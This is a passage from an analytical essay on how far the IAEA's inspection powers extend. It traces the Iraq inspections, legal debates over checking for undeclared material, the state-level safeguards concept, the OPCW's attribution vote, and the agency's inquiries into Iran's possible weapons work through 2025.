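The team then supervised the destruction of the programme. According to FAS, which drew on the agency's reports, the team oversaw the destruction of more than 50,000 square metres of floor space, 1,900 pieces of equipment and 600 tons of special alloys. The buildings destroyed included those at Al Atheer. The last of the highly enriched fuel left Iraq in February 1994. Kelley regrets the haste, because the team destroyed centrifuge rotors before anyone had studied how Iraq's designs had developed.

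Inspectors did far more work in Iraq than ordinary safeguards involve. Iraq's National Monitoring Directorate's *Iraq's fullfillment of the obligations under section C of UNSCR 687* (1997) counted 573 inspections and 5,057 inspector-days between May 1991 and July 1997, excluding long-term monitoring. That is roughly 800 inspector-days a year. An ordinary safeguards agreement allows 50 a year for each reactor, and Iraq had two reactors.

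Inspectors were free to search anywhere but didn't know where to look, and Iraq kept two large secrets for four years: the centrifuge work at Rashdiya and the crash programme. These came out only after Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan in August 1995. Iraqi officials then invited the agency to Baghdad, blamed Kamel for the concealment and revealed a cache of papers at his family's farm. In a letter reproduced in the UN Security Council's *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995), Blix reported that his staff had received almost a million pages on the nuclear programme.

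By then the agency had a permanent monitoring group in Baghdad. The IAEA's *The Implementation of United Nations Security Council Resolutions Relating to Iraq* (1996) records over 600 inspections in two years, most of them unannounced. Inspectors sampled rivers for traces of nuclear work and sent live video to Vienna. With UNSCOM they also visited "capable" sites, where there was suitable equipment but no sign of illegal work. A new mechanism required suppliers to report planned sales of listed equipment to Iraq. The agency had not received such reports before 1991, and it now received them only for Iraq.

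### How the powers ended

Inspectors still had to get into Iraq to use these powers. The agency's staff were away for 23 days in the autumn of 1997 (UN 1997), and the inspections ordered by the Council stopped in December 1998. Ordinary safeguards visits continued. On one of them, according to the IAEA, Iraq cooperated, but inspectors only verified sealed stocks of low-enriched, natural and depleted uranium. Mohamed ElBaradei, Blix's successor, warned that such visits were no substitute for the Council's inspections.

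The IAEA reported that inspectors returned on 27 November 2002 under a new Council resolution. Kelley describes a large, experienced team and an Iraqi government that now cooperated extensively, hoping to delay an invasion. In early 2003 the team searched Iraqi trading companies and obtained a huge store of records, which contradicted Western claims of a revived weapons programme. The team documented that Iraq had no nuclear weapons programme of any kind. The United States and its allies invaded in March anyway, which ended the inspections. According to Dawn, Iraqi scientists confirmed that September that there had been no programme for over a decade. They were working under the new provisional government by then, so they had little reason to protect the old one.

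### How much a different mandate explains

The Security Council lifted the IAEA's usual limits on subject matter, access and coercion in Iraq, but only for that one defeated state. Iraq's consent no longer set the terms of inspection, and the Council was ready to back the inspectors with sanctions and the threat of force. Under these conditions, the agency's technical focus was not enough to confine it to nuclear material, and inspectors also studied missile designs, company telexes, payrolls and explosives.

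For the most part, the Council simply wrote a different mandate. The IAEA (1997) described its work in Iraq to the Council as "a well-defined technical task", and the mandate covered components and research from the start. The agency had not stretched an inspection of uranium into a search for bomb designs. It was also not entirely the same agency, because it had no centrifuge specialists on its staff and few people who knew about weapons. Governments lent it these experts, and most of the Americans came from the US intelligence community.

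South Africa's case suggests that force wasn't essential either. In 1993 its government invited the agency to examine a nuclear weapons programme it had already dismantled. Kelley, who took part, reports that inspectors had wide access to sites, people and records, although the two sides agreed to leave out foreign suppliers and military delivery systems. The agency did this work without a Council resolution. It could investigate weapons work in Iraq because the Council had authorised it and in South Africa because the government had, and it needed force only in Iraq, where the government resisted.

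The reply therefore counts against using Iraq as an example of an agency enlarging its own powers. It doesn't show that the agency's ordinary limits would still hold if the Council decided to remove them, and in Iraq they didn't. The limits applied again once the Council's inspections stopped. Between 1998 and 2002 the agency had strong reasons to suspect Iraq and several years' experience of searching it, but on its ordinary visits its inspectors went back to checking sealed uranium.

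## How far the agency has widened its own reading of its powers

In Iraq, the inspectors got their wider mandate from the Security Council. Elsewhere, the agency relied on the safeguards agreements that states had been signing since the early 1970s. After 1991 it began to ask whether each state had declared all its nuclear material, and later it began to tailor inspections to the state. It claimed that the existing agreements authorized both changes, which makes them the strongest candidates for a case of the agency enlarging its own mandate.

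### May the agency look for undeclared material?

The legal dispute concerns states that have a comprehensive safeguards agreement but no Additional Protocol in force, such as Iran. Laura Rockwood, who had recently retired after 28 years in the agency's legal office, argued in *The IAEA's State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences* (2014) that the agency may check completeness in these states too. Daniel Joyner, an American law professor, replied the same month in Arms Control Law's *A Response to Laura Rockwood* (2014).

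Rockwood starts from paragraph 2 of INFCIRC/153, the model for comprehensive safeguards agreements. That paragraph gives the agency a right and an obligation to ensure that safeguards apply to "all" nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities. During the negotiations of 1970–71, one country proposed limiting inspection to material the state had reported, and the other delegations rejected this. Rockwood concludes that the agency checked only declared material for twenty years out of habit, and that it could also check for undeclared material without any change in the law.

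Joyner points out that the same paragraph has safeguards apply "in accordance with the terms of this Agreement". Apart from the special inspection, those terms are mostly procedures for checking declared material. He thinks it would make no sense for the drafters to give the agency a task without the tools for half of it. He also quotes the agency's official history and the memoirs of Mohamed ElBaradei, who headed its legal office before becoming Director General. Both describe the agency's job before 1991 as checking what states had declared.

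Joyner adds that Rockwood's reading would let inspectors go anywhere, as often as they liked. A state that signed the Additional Protocol would therefore reduce the agency's powers, because the Protocol limits access. Rockwood did not claim such a power, though the objection would be strong if she had. She separates the duty to check completeness from the means of doing it, and accepts that a comprehensive agreement provides few means apart from special inspections. Joyner calls the distinction illusory, but it is common elsewhere. For example, a company's auditor may have to judge whether the accounts are complete without any right to search the directors' homes.

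Their positions are closer than they sound, since both accept that, without a Protocol, inspectors normally need a special inspection to reach an undeclared site. They disagree about whether the agency may look for signs of undeclared material and whether it may withhold its assurance while questions remain open. Rockwood reports that some critics would let the agency follow up such signs but not look for them. Under that rule, the agency would have to rely on luck and foreign intelligence services for its leads, which a government worried about political bias should not want.

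Christopher Ford, a former US official, had already pointed out in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *"All" materials means all materials* that Joyner's view would let a state put even open nuclear work beyond safeguards by leaving it out of its declaration. Joyner (2012) accused Ford of picking phrases from the first two articles of the agreement and ignoring the rest.

### What the Board's statements can settle

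Rockwood also relies on decisions by the Board of Governors. In March 1995 the Board approved a summary by its chairman, who said the system should let the agency verify the "correctness and completeness" of declarations. The agency has cited this summary ever since, including in its reports on Iran.

Joyner disputes the weight of the Board's text in Arms Control Law's *New IAEA DG report on Iran Still Incorrect on the Legal Mandate* (2013). The Board accepted the text only as the view of a broad majority, after several governors had objected. The Board was also discussing a package that included the future Protocol, so Joyner thinks the majority expected new agreements to supply the authority. In any case, he argues, each safeguards agreement is a treaty between the agency and one state, and the agency can't settle its meaning by a vote of its own governors.

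The argument about the future Protocol is weak. In the same summary, the chairman mentioned wider access under either existing or new authority and left open the legal basis of particular measures. The Board had also asked for completeness checks in South Africa in 1991 and North Korea in 1993, before anyone had drafted a Protocol.

The argument from bilateral treaties is much better, and the agency's staff had made it first. In February 1995 the Secretariat told the Board that the agreements could be read in two ways: either the duty to verify completeness implied the powers needed to carry it out, or each power had to be explicit. Rosenthal and colleagues record how governments responded. Spain favoured a generous reading and Egypt a restrictive one. France, for the European Union, wanted states to give explicit new commitments for anything beyond the existing agreements, and Sudan took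 a similar position for the Group of 77, a bloc of developing countries. The Secretariat advised caution because the agency could not interpret the agreements alone. The United States also came to favour new legal instruments, which would avoid a debate about where the old powers ended.

In Arms Control Law's *Additional Protocol Negotiating History* (2014), Joyner cites this record to support his view. The record does support him on access. Rosenthal and colleagues conclude that the Protocol's existence suggests, politically if not also legally, that the agency cannot use Protocol measures in a state that hasn't accepted them. The record supports him less on completeness, because governments were mainly arguing about the means, and neither of the Secretariat's two readings denied that the duty existed.

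The text better supports Rockwood's argument that the agency must check completeness and Joyner's argument that this duty brings no extra right of entry. The agency's practice fits both conclusions. It looks for signs of undeclared material in every state with a comprehensive agreement, but reports that a state has no such material only when a Protocol is in force.

The Board can still act on its own reading, even if lawyers reject it. A state can take most disputes about its safeguards agreement to arbitration, but it cannot challenge there a Board finding that the agency cannot verify that no nuclear material has been diverted.

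### South Africa as a precedent

South Africa joined the NPT in July 1991, after producing highly enriched uranium outside safeguards for years. That September, the Board and the General Conference asked the Director General to verify the correctness and completeness of South Africa's inventory. The country had an ordinary comprehensive safeguards agreement, and the Additional Protocol was still six years away.

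The inspectors used the enrichment plants' old operating records to estimate how much uranium the plants should have produced, and compared that estimate with what the government had declared. In 1992 the agency reported that it had found no evidence that the inventory was incomplete.

In March 1993 President F. W. de Klerk revealed that South Africa had built six nuclear bombs and taken them apart before it joined the treaty. This didn't make the 1992 finding wrong, because the uranium from the bombs had gone back into the stock that inspectors were checking. The agency still used "completeness" to refer to nuclear material, so an inventory could be complete even if the government had said nothing about its weapons. Inspectors examined the weapons programme itself only after the government invited them to.

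Some states have since argued that decisions about South Africa and North Korea applied only to those two countries. Rockwood replies that the two agreements are the same in substance as other states' agreements. That is a good answer on the duty to check that declarations are complete, but it doesn't cover the access South Africa gave, which went beyond its agreement because the government wanted to be believed. North Korea, under the same kind of agreement, kept inspectors out of the two sites they asked to see.

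### Rules on outside information

Hans Blix, then Director General, told the Board in December 1991 that no inspectorate could search a whole country blindly for undeclared material. He wanted to use information from the media and national intelligence services as well as official reports. He acknowledged that people might supply information for ulterior motives, but thought refusing it altogether would be a worse mistake. Staff would examine each item critically, and the Director General would decide whether it justified asking for a special inspection.

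North Korea was the first important test. The agency's own checks had found an anomaly in the country's declaration. The agency then used satellite images from a member state to identify two undeclared sites where waste samples might explain the anomaly. In February 1993 the Board declared access to the sites "essential and urgent", and so implicitly approved the use of such images.

The IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014) explains the agency's current rules for handling information. The agency sorts information into three groups: what the state provides, what the agency learns from its own work, and everything else, including open sources and third parties. It expects the overwhelming majority to come from the first two. Staff must review and validate outside information and, where appropriate, ask the state to explain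 it. They keep it under a confidentiality regime that the Board approved in 1997. The Secretariat must base its conclusions on its own findings, so it can raise a question because of a foreign intelligence file but should not use the file to settle that question.

A state doesn't have to provide anything beyond its existing obligations when it replies to the agency. In a statement reproduced by Iran Watch, a website that follows the country's weapons programmes, Iran insisted that access to open sources gave the agency no right to demand more information or access than the safeguards agreement allowed.

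These rules offer some protection against false information but much less against selective information. Governments with satellites and spies choose which leads to pass on, and are unlikely to pass on many about their friends. Even if each lead is accurate and the agency handles it fairly, the leads as a whole might point mostly at one group of countries. This later became a serious dispute over the documents alleging Iranian weapons work.

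### From uniform criteria to a plan for each state

The state-level concept replaces the uniform Safeguards Criteria with a plan for each state. The agency introduced the first such plan in 2001 and the name in its safeguards report for 2004. By 2013 it had plans for 53 states.

The IAEA's *The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards Implementation at the State Level* (2013) describes a method with the same three aims for every state with a comprehensive agreement: to detect diversion of declared material, undeclared production or processing at declared sites, and undeclared material or activities anywhere in the country. Analysts then map the technically plausible ways the state could acquire enough material for a bomb, without guessing what it intends.

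Suppose a country has one reactor and no other nuclear plants. It could divert spent fuel and separate the plutonium at a secret reprocessing plant. One technical objective would be to detect signs of reprocessing. To meet it, the agency might take environmental samples at research institutes, follow the country's published research, or visit further sites if a Protocol allows it. Analysts rank the paths and objectives by importance, and staff turn them into a yearly plan.

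The plan depends heavily on which agreements the state has accepted and on whether the agency has drawn the broader conclusion, its strongest assurance, about it. The 2013 report describes three situations:

| The state has | Paths covered each year | Basis for inspections at declared sites |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A comprehensive agreement only | All plausible paths | Mainly the uniform criteria |
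| A Protocol as well, but no broader conclusion | All plausible paths | Mainly the uniform criteria |
| A Protocol and the broader conclusion | Selected paths | Priorities set for that state |

To draw the broader conclusion, the agency must finish its evaluation and find no indication of diversion or of undeclared material or activities. This is weaker than proof that nothing is hidden, which no inspectorate could provide, but the conclusion still changes inspections a good deal. In Rockwood's example, the agency can cut its visits to a power reactor that uses low-enriched uranium from four a year to one if it is satisfied that the country has no secret reprocessing.

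The agency needed such savings. According to the 2014 supplement, material under safeguards had grown by 14 per cent in five years, and the agency had added 136 facilities and other locations without a matching increase in resources.

### The objections of 2012–14

In 2010 the safeguards department announced that it would extend the concept to all states. Rockwood says there was no serious challenge until 2012, when Russia attacked the plan for reasons that were "not entirely apparent". Russia had supported the earlier reforms and, as a nuclear-weapon state, had no comprehensive agreement of its own. Other governments shared some of Russia's concerns. Rockwood says they feared that the agency would make political judgements about states, and asked what counted as safeguards-relevant information and why the Secretariat could go ahead without the approval of the Board or the General Conference.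 *Lexical History of the State level Concept* (2021) places the height of the argument between 2012 and 2014.

The Director General issued an eleven-page report in August 2013 at the General Conference's request. Governors had many more questions, and the Secretariat held six technical meetings with member states between January and July 2014 before issuing a supplement of about sixty pages. The agency promised in the supplement that the concept would create no new rights or obligations for either side and would not change the interpretation of existing ones. It also ruled out using the concept to obtain Protocol access from states without a Protocol.

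The agency listed the only six factors that could make one state's plan differ from another's:

- its type of agreement and the conclusion the agency has drawn
- its fuel cycle and technical capabilities
- the quality of its accounting system
- the agency's ability to use particular measures there, such as unannounced inspections
- its cooperation with the agency
- the agency's experience in the country

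Most of these factors are matters of fact, but cooperation is harder to judge. The agency gives reasonable examples, such as whether reports arrive on time and whether the state helps to resolve anomalies. Still, a government that contests an inspector's request on legal grounds could worry that staff will judge it uncooperative. The agency says it doesn't grade states or consider politics. Outsiders have trouble checking this because the agency's plan for each state is an internal document, though the agency consults the state about it, especially about inspections on the ground.

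The Vienna Group of Ten, however, an informal group of mostly European states, welcomed the work and urged others to support it. An IAEA record shows that at the General Conference in September 2014, Brazil proposed adding a paragraph to the safeguards resolution to balance passages about states' compliance with their obligations. Algeria backed the proposal because it stressed the agency's own duty to respect the agreements that states had signed.

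### A wider mandate or a fuller use of the old one?

The search for undeclared material was mostly a fuller use of the original mandate. The agreements had covered "all" nuclear material since the 1970s, and when the agency wanted routine access to more places, it asked governments to accept a Protocol. Each state could refuse, so an organisation intent on enlarging its own powers would have had little reason to ask.

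The state-level concept is a less clear case. It added no subject matter, and a tailored plan can increase routine inspections only up to the ceiling the state has already accepted. But it gave the staff more discretion. Under the uniform criteria, a government could check the rules for its type of plant and complain if inspectors came more often than required. It is much harder to contest a ranking of acquisition paths.

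The Board's main check was to make the Secretariat explain itself. In 2013 the Board only "took note" of the report, which signifies neither approval nor disapproval, and the Director General recommended the same treatment for the supplement. This gave governments written promises they can quote if the agency breaks them, but no new way to enforce them. The agency also kept using the concept. NTI (the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American research organisation) reports that the agency had updated its first 53 plans by 2016 and was developing others.

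The agency still doesn't draw the broader conclusion for states without an Additional Protocol, although doing so would have been an easy way to claim more authority under the old agreements.

### The vote at the chemical weapons inspectorate

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, gained a new function much more openly. Its fact-finding team in Syria could establish whether someone had used chemical weapons, but not who had done so. A joint body with the United Nations named culprits from 2015 until late 2017, when Russia vetoed its renewal in the Security Council.

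Britain and its allies then took the matter to a special session of the OPCW's member states. On 27 June 2018 they voted 82 to 24 to have the organisation identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. When consensus fails, the convention requires a two-thirds majority of those present and voting, and the proposal got 77 per cent. Russia argued that the decision went beyond the convention and intruded on the Security Council's role. In April 2020 the new investigation team attributed three attacks in March 2017 to the Syrian air force.

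The OPCW's members thus added a highly contentious task without amending the treaty, over the objections of the state it targeted. Opponents at least knew what they were voting on and when. At the IAEA, the staff developed the state-level concept for about a decade before it met serious resistance, and the Board never held a comparable vote on whether to adopt it. A two-thirds rule would have required the Board to decide openly, but it would also have let a large majority impose its decision on the rest.

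Neither route gave inspectors a new way into an unwilling country. Syria refused to cooperate with the OPCW's new team, which had to rely on interviews, samples and other evidence it could get without the government's help.

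## Iran's suspected weapons work and the limits of the agency's reach

Rockwood and Joyner disagreed about undeclared nuclear material. In Iran, the agency also spent years asking about detonators, computer models and a missile warhead, none of which is nuclear material. It called these matters the "possible military dimensions" of Iran's nuclear programme. If the agency was ever going to extend its reach beyond nuclear material to the other parts of a bomb, it had good reason to do so in Iran.

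### The documents that started the inquiry

The first evidence against Iran concerned uranium. In August 2002 an Iranian exile group revealed nuclear sites that Iran had not reported. Over the next two years inspectors confirmed that Iran had used undeclared material in experiments going back to around 1980, in breach of its safeguards agreement.

In 2005 the agency learned of evidence from a member state that included more than a thousand pages of letters, reports, slides, videos and engineering drawings. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2011), the papers described a project to produce "green salt" (a uranium compound), tests of high explosives, and the redesign of a missile's nose section to carry a new payload. The agency called these activities the "alleged studies".

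Mohamed ElBaradei, then Director General, said in a 2005 interview that the agency had no "all-encompassing mandate to look for every computer study on weaponization", according to the US Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2019). In February 2006 he told the Board that the agency had only limited legal authority to pursue possible weapons work without some link to nuclear material. The report adds that the agency may ask to visit a site without showing such a link. But member states disagree about its rights at sites where nobody suspects nuclear material, and the Board would be more likely to back a special inspection if the link were close.

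Iran and the agency agreed on a list of questions in 2007 and had settled most of them by February 2008. In May 2008, Iran gave a 117-page reply about the alleged studies. It confirmed some of the people, places and organisations named in the papers but called the papers forgeries. It also worried that full answers would expose secrets about its conventional weapons and missiles. The agency proposed ways to protect those secrets, but Iran didn't provide the information, and from August 2008 it stopped discussing the subject substantively.

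The agency later found the kind of link that ElBaradei had in mind. In May 2008 it could not yet show Iran any connection between the uranium work, which the papers called Project 5, and the missile work, which they called Project 111. It then saw documents in which uranium from Project 5 would go to a secret enrichment programme and the product would become metal for the new warhead. If the documents were genuine, a study of a missile's nose section was also evidence about nuclear material.

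### What the agency published in 2011

Yukiya Amano, who succeeded ElBaradei in 2009, set out the evidence in an annex to his November 2011 report. The annex covered 12 topics, most of them steps towards an implosion bomb, in which conventional explosives squeeze a uranium core until it can sustain a chain reaction.

The explosives around the core have to go off almost together, which takes very fast detonators. Iran told the agency it had fired two or three of its own detonators within about a microsecond of each other, and said they were for civil and conventional military use. Each detonator creates a blast wave that spreads outwards from a point, so the designer needs a "multipoint initiation" system to turn this into a smooth wave moving inwards. A member state reported that Iran had tested such a system in 2003 on a hemispherical shell of explosive, recording the result with optical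 fibres and a high-speed camera.

Designers then test the squeezing on a dense substitute for the core, such as tungsten. Engineers call these tests hydrodynamic, because the metal flows like a liquid. Finally, a small neutron source at the centre must start the chain reaction at the right moment. The agency had information that Iran had made capsules for such a source and might have tested them.

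Most of this evidence dated from before the end of 2003, when senior officials reportedly ordered a halt to the programme, known as the AMAD Plan. But two member states reported that in 2008 and 2009 Iranians had modelled how a compressed uranium core would behave and how large an explosion it would produce. The agency couldn't see any use for such calculations other than a nuclear explosive.

In Project 111, engineers worked through at least 14 designs for fitting a spherical payload into the Shahab 3 missile. The firing system would let the payload explode either in the air or on impact. With outside experts, the agency ruled out the other payloads that might need an airburst, such as chemical weapons. Iranian officials agreed in 2008 that the work would amount to a nuclear weapons programme if the information were true, but denied that it was true.

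The agency judged its information "overall, credible". Besides the alleged studies, it had material from more than ten member states, satellite images and its own interviews. One interview was with a foreign explosives expert who had spent much of his career in his own country's weapons programme. He had been in Iran from about 1996 to 2002, ostensibly to help make tiny industrial diamonds.

Iran objected that electronic files are easy to fake. The agency thought the collection was too large, and its technical details too consistent, for forgery to be likely. That is a good argument against the whole collection being forged, but a weaker one against a few false pages having been added to a genuine set. Governments that share intelligence with each other are also not fully independent sources. Stronger support came in 2015, when agency staff visited two workshops described in the files and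 found that their equipment and capabilities matched the descriptions.

### Parchin

Iran let the agency visit Parchin, a military complex near Tehran, twice in 2005. Inspectors picked the areas of interest from satellite images and found nothing relevant. The building that later interested them was outside those areas.

Member states later reported that Iran had installed a large cylinder there in 2000 and then put up a building around it. The cylinder could contain the detonation of up to 70 kg of high explosives, which would make it suitable for hydrodynamic tests. The agency asked to see the building in February 2012 and got access three and a half years later.

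Satellite images from those years, described in the IAEA's *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran’s Nuclear Programme* (2015), show a covering over the building, new parts for its walls and roof, and large amounts of liquid running out of it. Iran also demolished five other structures and scraped the ground over a wide area.

The two sides eventually agreed on a visual check and environmental sampling. The agency said it made sure the samples came from the right place and kept control of them afterwards, but it did not say that its own inspectors took them. Amano and his head of safeguards entered the building on 20 September 2015. They saw no cylinder, but noticed recent refurbishment and a ventilation system that seemed incomplete. Iran said it had always used the building to store chemicals for making explosives. The samples contained none of the compounds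 that long-term storage would have left. They contained two particles of what looked like processed natural uranium, which the agency considered too few to indicate that anyone had used nuclear material there.

Amano concluded that the evidence did not support Iran's account of the building and that the clean-up had "seriously undermined" verification. His inspectors did not have the ledgers or sealed containers they could have checked at a fuel plant, so they could only look for what the builders had left behind.

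The agency also lacked its usual means of getting into an undeclared site. Iran had stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2006, and the agency did not use a special inspection. Security Council resolution 1929 of June 2010 required Iran to give access without delay to every site, person and document that the agency requested in order to settle the military questions, but the agency gained access only under an arrangement that Iran had accepted.

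### The assessment of December 2015

On 14 July 2015, the day Iran and six world powers concluded their nuclear deal, Iran and the agency signed a "road-map" for settling the military questions by the end of the year. Iran had to provide written explanations by 15 August, and the Director General had to deliver his final assessment by 15 December. The road-map did not require Iran's answers to be satisfactory before he delivered it.

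The agency's conclusions varied a good deal from topic to topic:

| Topic | Conclusion in 2015 |
| --- | --- |
| Organisation | Before the end of 2003 Iran had a structure suitable for coordinating bomb-related work |
| Detonators | Relevant to a bomb, though civilian and conventional military use was growing |
| Multipoint initiation | Relevant to a bomb and to a small number of other uses |
| Computer modelling | Iran modelled a nuclear explosive device before 2004 and between 2005 and 2009, but the calculations were incomplete |
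| Neutron source | One of the earlier indicators was weaker than the agency had thought |
| Missile payload | Two of the workshops existed; no other new information |
| Preparations for a nuclear test | No new information since 2011 |

The agency found that Iran had carried out "a range of activities relevant to the development of a nuclear explosive device". These were part of a coordinated effort before the end of 2003, and some continued afterwards without that coordination. They did not go beyond feasibility studies, scientific studies and the acquisition of certain relevant skills and capabilities. The agency had no credible indications of such activities after 2009.

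The agency had found no credible indications that nuclear material was diverted in connection with the possible military dimensions. It had also found no signs of an undeclared fuel cycle, apart from activities that Iran had belatedly declared. Member states had reported, however, that the weapons programme had kilogram quantities of uranium metal available but had not used them. The agency judged that any such quantity would have been within the uncertainty of its accounts.

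In August 2011 inspectors measured the natural uranium left from old experiments at the Jabr Ibn Hayan laboratory in Tehran and found 19.8 kg less than the 270.7 kg the operator had declared, a difference of about 7 per cent. That would be alarming at a fuel plant, but part of this material was process waste, which is much harder to measure. In 2014 the agency decided that the difference was within the measurement uncertainty.

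The Board met on 15 December 2015 specifically to consider Amano's findings, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA adopts final assessment on Iranian nuclear program*. It adopted a resolution noting that Iran had cooperated with the road-map and that this "closes the Board's consideration" of the matter. Iran still denied that any coordinated weapons programme had existed. A month later the nuclear deal took effect and the earlier Security Council resolutions, including 1929, ended.

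### Section T

The nuclear deal, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, banned specific kinds of weapons work in Section T of its first annex. Iran could not develop explosively driven neutron sources or use computer models to simulate nuclear explosive devices. It could develop multipoint detonation systems, or diagnostic equipment such as flash X-ray machines suited to testing a bomb, only if the commission overseeing the deal approved them for another purpose and the work was open to monitoring. The ban covered largely the same topics as the 2011 annex and applied whether or not uranium was present.

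Section T did not provide for declarations or routine inspections of these activities, unlike the parts of the deal that covered enrichment. Amano said in 2017 that he had limited tools for checking compliance with the section, and he asked the parties to the deal to clarify what they wanted. Russia thought the section was outside the agency's remit, while the United States wanted the agency to check compliance.

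The deal's general access rules let inspectors ask to visit undeclared places, including military ones, over "activities inconsistent with" the deal, according to the Congressional Research Service. On a plain reading, such activities include anything banned by Section T, so the agency could have followed up a specific lead. But without declarations it had no baseline, and it could hardly have established that nobody in Iran was running a forbidden calculation. By August 2019 the agency was reporting that it continued to verify the Section T restrictions, but it hadn't reported whether it had asked to visit any military site.

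### The seized archive and the uranium traces

On the night of 31 January 2018, Israeli agents broke into a warehouse in Tehran and took part of Iran's archive of its weapons programme. They took 55,000 pages and 183 compact discs holding another 55,000 files, according to *Politics vs. Protocol* (2019) by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington research group that opposed the nuclear deal. FDD reports that American and British intelligence officials considered the files genuine, and that Israel thought it had taken only 20 to 50 per cent of the archive.

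The files revealed a plan for five warheads, an underground test site and more explosive tests at Parchin than the agency had known about. They also contained "deception folders" that recorded what Iran had told inspectors, so that officials could keep their account consistent. FDD quotes a group of Harvard arms control scholars who concluded in April 2019 that the agency's 2015 assessment "unfortunately, was not correct", because Iran had gone considerably beyond feasibility studies.

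The agency's first public response was a restrained statement by a spokesperson on 1 May 2018, which repeated the 2015 findings (IAEA, 2018). That September, Israel's prime minister named a second warehouse, at Turquzabad in Tehran, and said Iran was already emptying it.

In 2019 the agency asked Iran about possible undeclared material. The IAEA (2025) cites two legal grounds for its questions. Article 69 of Iran's safeguards agreement requires Iran to clarify its reports when asked. Article 4.d of the Additional Protocol, which Iran was applying again under the nuclear deal, requires the agency to give a state the chance to clear up an inconsistency. Neither article mentions weapons. Inspectors went to Turquzabad in 2019 and to sites known as Varamin and Marivan in 2020, and found particles of processed uranium at all three. They did not sample a fourth site, Lavisan-Shian, because Iran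 had cleared it thoroughly years before.

The traces were a tiny fraction of a significant quantity. But Iran had declared no nuclear material at these places, and its safeguards agreement covers all nuclear material, so the agency could now ask where the uranium had come from and where it was. This was a much stronger position than at Parchin, where the agency had only two uranium particles and a disagreement about an empty building.

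The 2011 annex had already named Marivan as the region where Iran tested its hemispherical explosives. The agency corrected this in 2015, saying that "Marivan" was the name of a location and that the test had not taken place in the region of that name. In later comments, Iran placed the site's bunker at Abadeh, so anyone relying on the 2011 annex would have searched the wrong part of the country.

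### The report of May 2025

In November 2024 the Board asked for a full assessment of "the possible presence or use of undeclared nuclear material", according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). The resulting report of 31 May 2025 ran to 22 pages.

*Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025* (Albright, Burkhard and Stricker, 2025) goes through the agency's findings site by site. The agency connected all four sites for the first time, concluding that Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Marivan had been part of an undeclared, structured nuclear programme, and that Turquzabad had stored what was left of it until 2018.

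Iran ran a pilot plant for converting uranium at Varamin until 2003. The agency listed equipment that Iran had removed from the plant, including small cylinders for uranium hexafluoride, the gas that goes into centrifuges. The agency had no information on whether Iran built the larger plant planned to follow it.

At least twice in 2003, Iranians at Lavisan-Shian drilled and processed natural uranium to make neutron sources of the kind that start a bomb's chain reaction. They then fitted the sources into scaled-down implosion systems and exploded them. In 2015 the agency played down one of its indicators of this work.

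Four tests at Marivan in 2003 used full-scale hemispherical implosion systems. The agency assessed that Iran had also planned a "cold test" there, in which natural or depleted uranium would probably have replaced the weapon-grade core. It did not know whether that test took place.

The agency traced the uranium for the neutron sources to the Jabr Ibn Hayan laboratory, where old experiments had yielded about 10 kg of undeclared metal. It couldn't determine whether that metal was still missing, had been used in other work, or had been mixed with declared stocks. Ten kilograms of natural uranium is a thousandth of a significant quantity, so material accounting would never have detected the loss under its normal targets.

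Albright and colleagues complain that the agency omitted most of the roughly 15 other major sites of the AMAD Plan and never named the plan itself. They may be right that this leaves the history incomplete, but the Board had asked about nuclear material, and the four places were the ones where the agency had been investigating it since 2019.

Iran replied within days in its *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), arguing that the Board had closed these matters in 2015 and that the agency was relying on unverified claims from Israel, a hostile state. It said that Varamin had been used to extract sodium sulphate and that the explosions at Marivan had disposed of old munitions. It blamed sabotage for the uranium particles at Turquzabad and Varamin. It also insisted that nothing was missing from the laboratory, because the material there had been under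 agency seal since 2003.

Some of these answers are better than others. A seal applied in 2003 can't show what left the laboratory before then. Sabotage is possible in principle, but Iran acknowledges in its reply that the agency found its information on this insufficient. Iran's complaint about procedure is fairer. It says that the agency first raised the neutron sources and the gas cylinders in the report, without discussing them with Iran beforehand. Iran is also right that much of the account of what happened in 2003 depends on outside information, including photographs. The agency's own samples show that processed uranium was present at three of the places, but not what it was for.

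The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern* found a clear and compelling case that Iran had broken its safeguards obligations. In *Iran Response to IAEA Board Report* (2025), on the blog Soldier of the Pen, a long-standing member of the safeguards staff regretted how polarised the Board had become but called Iran's accusations against the safeguards department unjustified.

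### Was the closure in 2015 political?

FDD argues that politics held the agency back, both before and after Israel took the archive, because agency leaders hesitated to look closely at anything that might bring down the nuclear deal. The timetable gives this charge some support. The deal required Iran to complete the road-map's steps, which it could do while giving answers the agency didn't believe. The Board closed the item even though Amano had reported that Iran's work at Parchin had seriously undermined verification, and even though he had learned nothing new on several topics since 2011.

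Amano called his assessment "factual, technically sound and balanced", the IAEA reported at the time. The text partly supports this. Iran denied ever modelling a nuclear device, but the agency concluded that Iran had done so until 2009. Someone trying to protect the deal at all costs would probably have left that conclusion out. The agency didn't have the archive yet, so the Harvard group's criticism shows that the assessment was wrong in hindsight, not that Amano slanted it.

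The decision to close the file on a diplomatic schedule looks political, but there is little evidence that politics shaped the findings. The weakest finding is that the work did not go beyond feasibility studies. Iran had spent years altering the most important building, so the agency was poorly placed to rule out more advanced work. It would have been safer for the agency to report that it could not tell how far the work had gone.

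Closing the item also settled less than Iran claims. The Board ended its own consideration of a list of past questions, but Iran still had to declare its nuclear material. In the same resolution, the Board asked the Director General to report any new concern about Iran's safeguards obligations. The agency reopened the subject in 2019 without having to overturn the decision.

### Does weapons work without uranium fall under the agreement?

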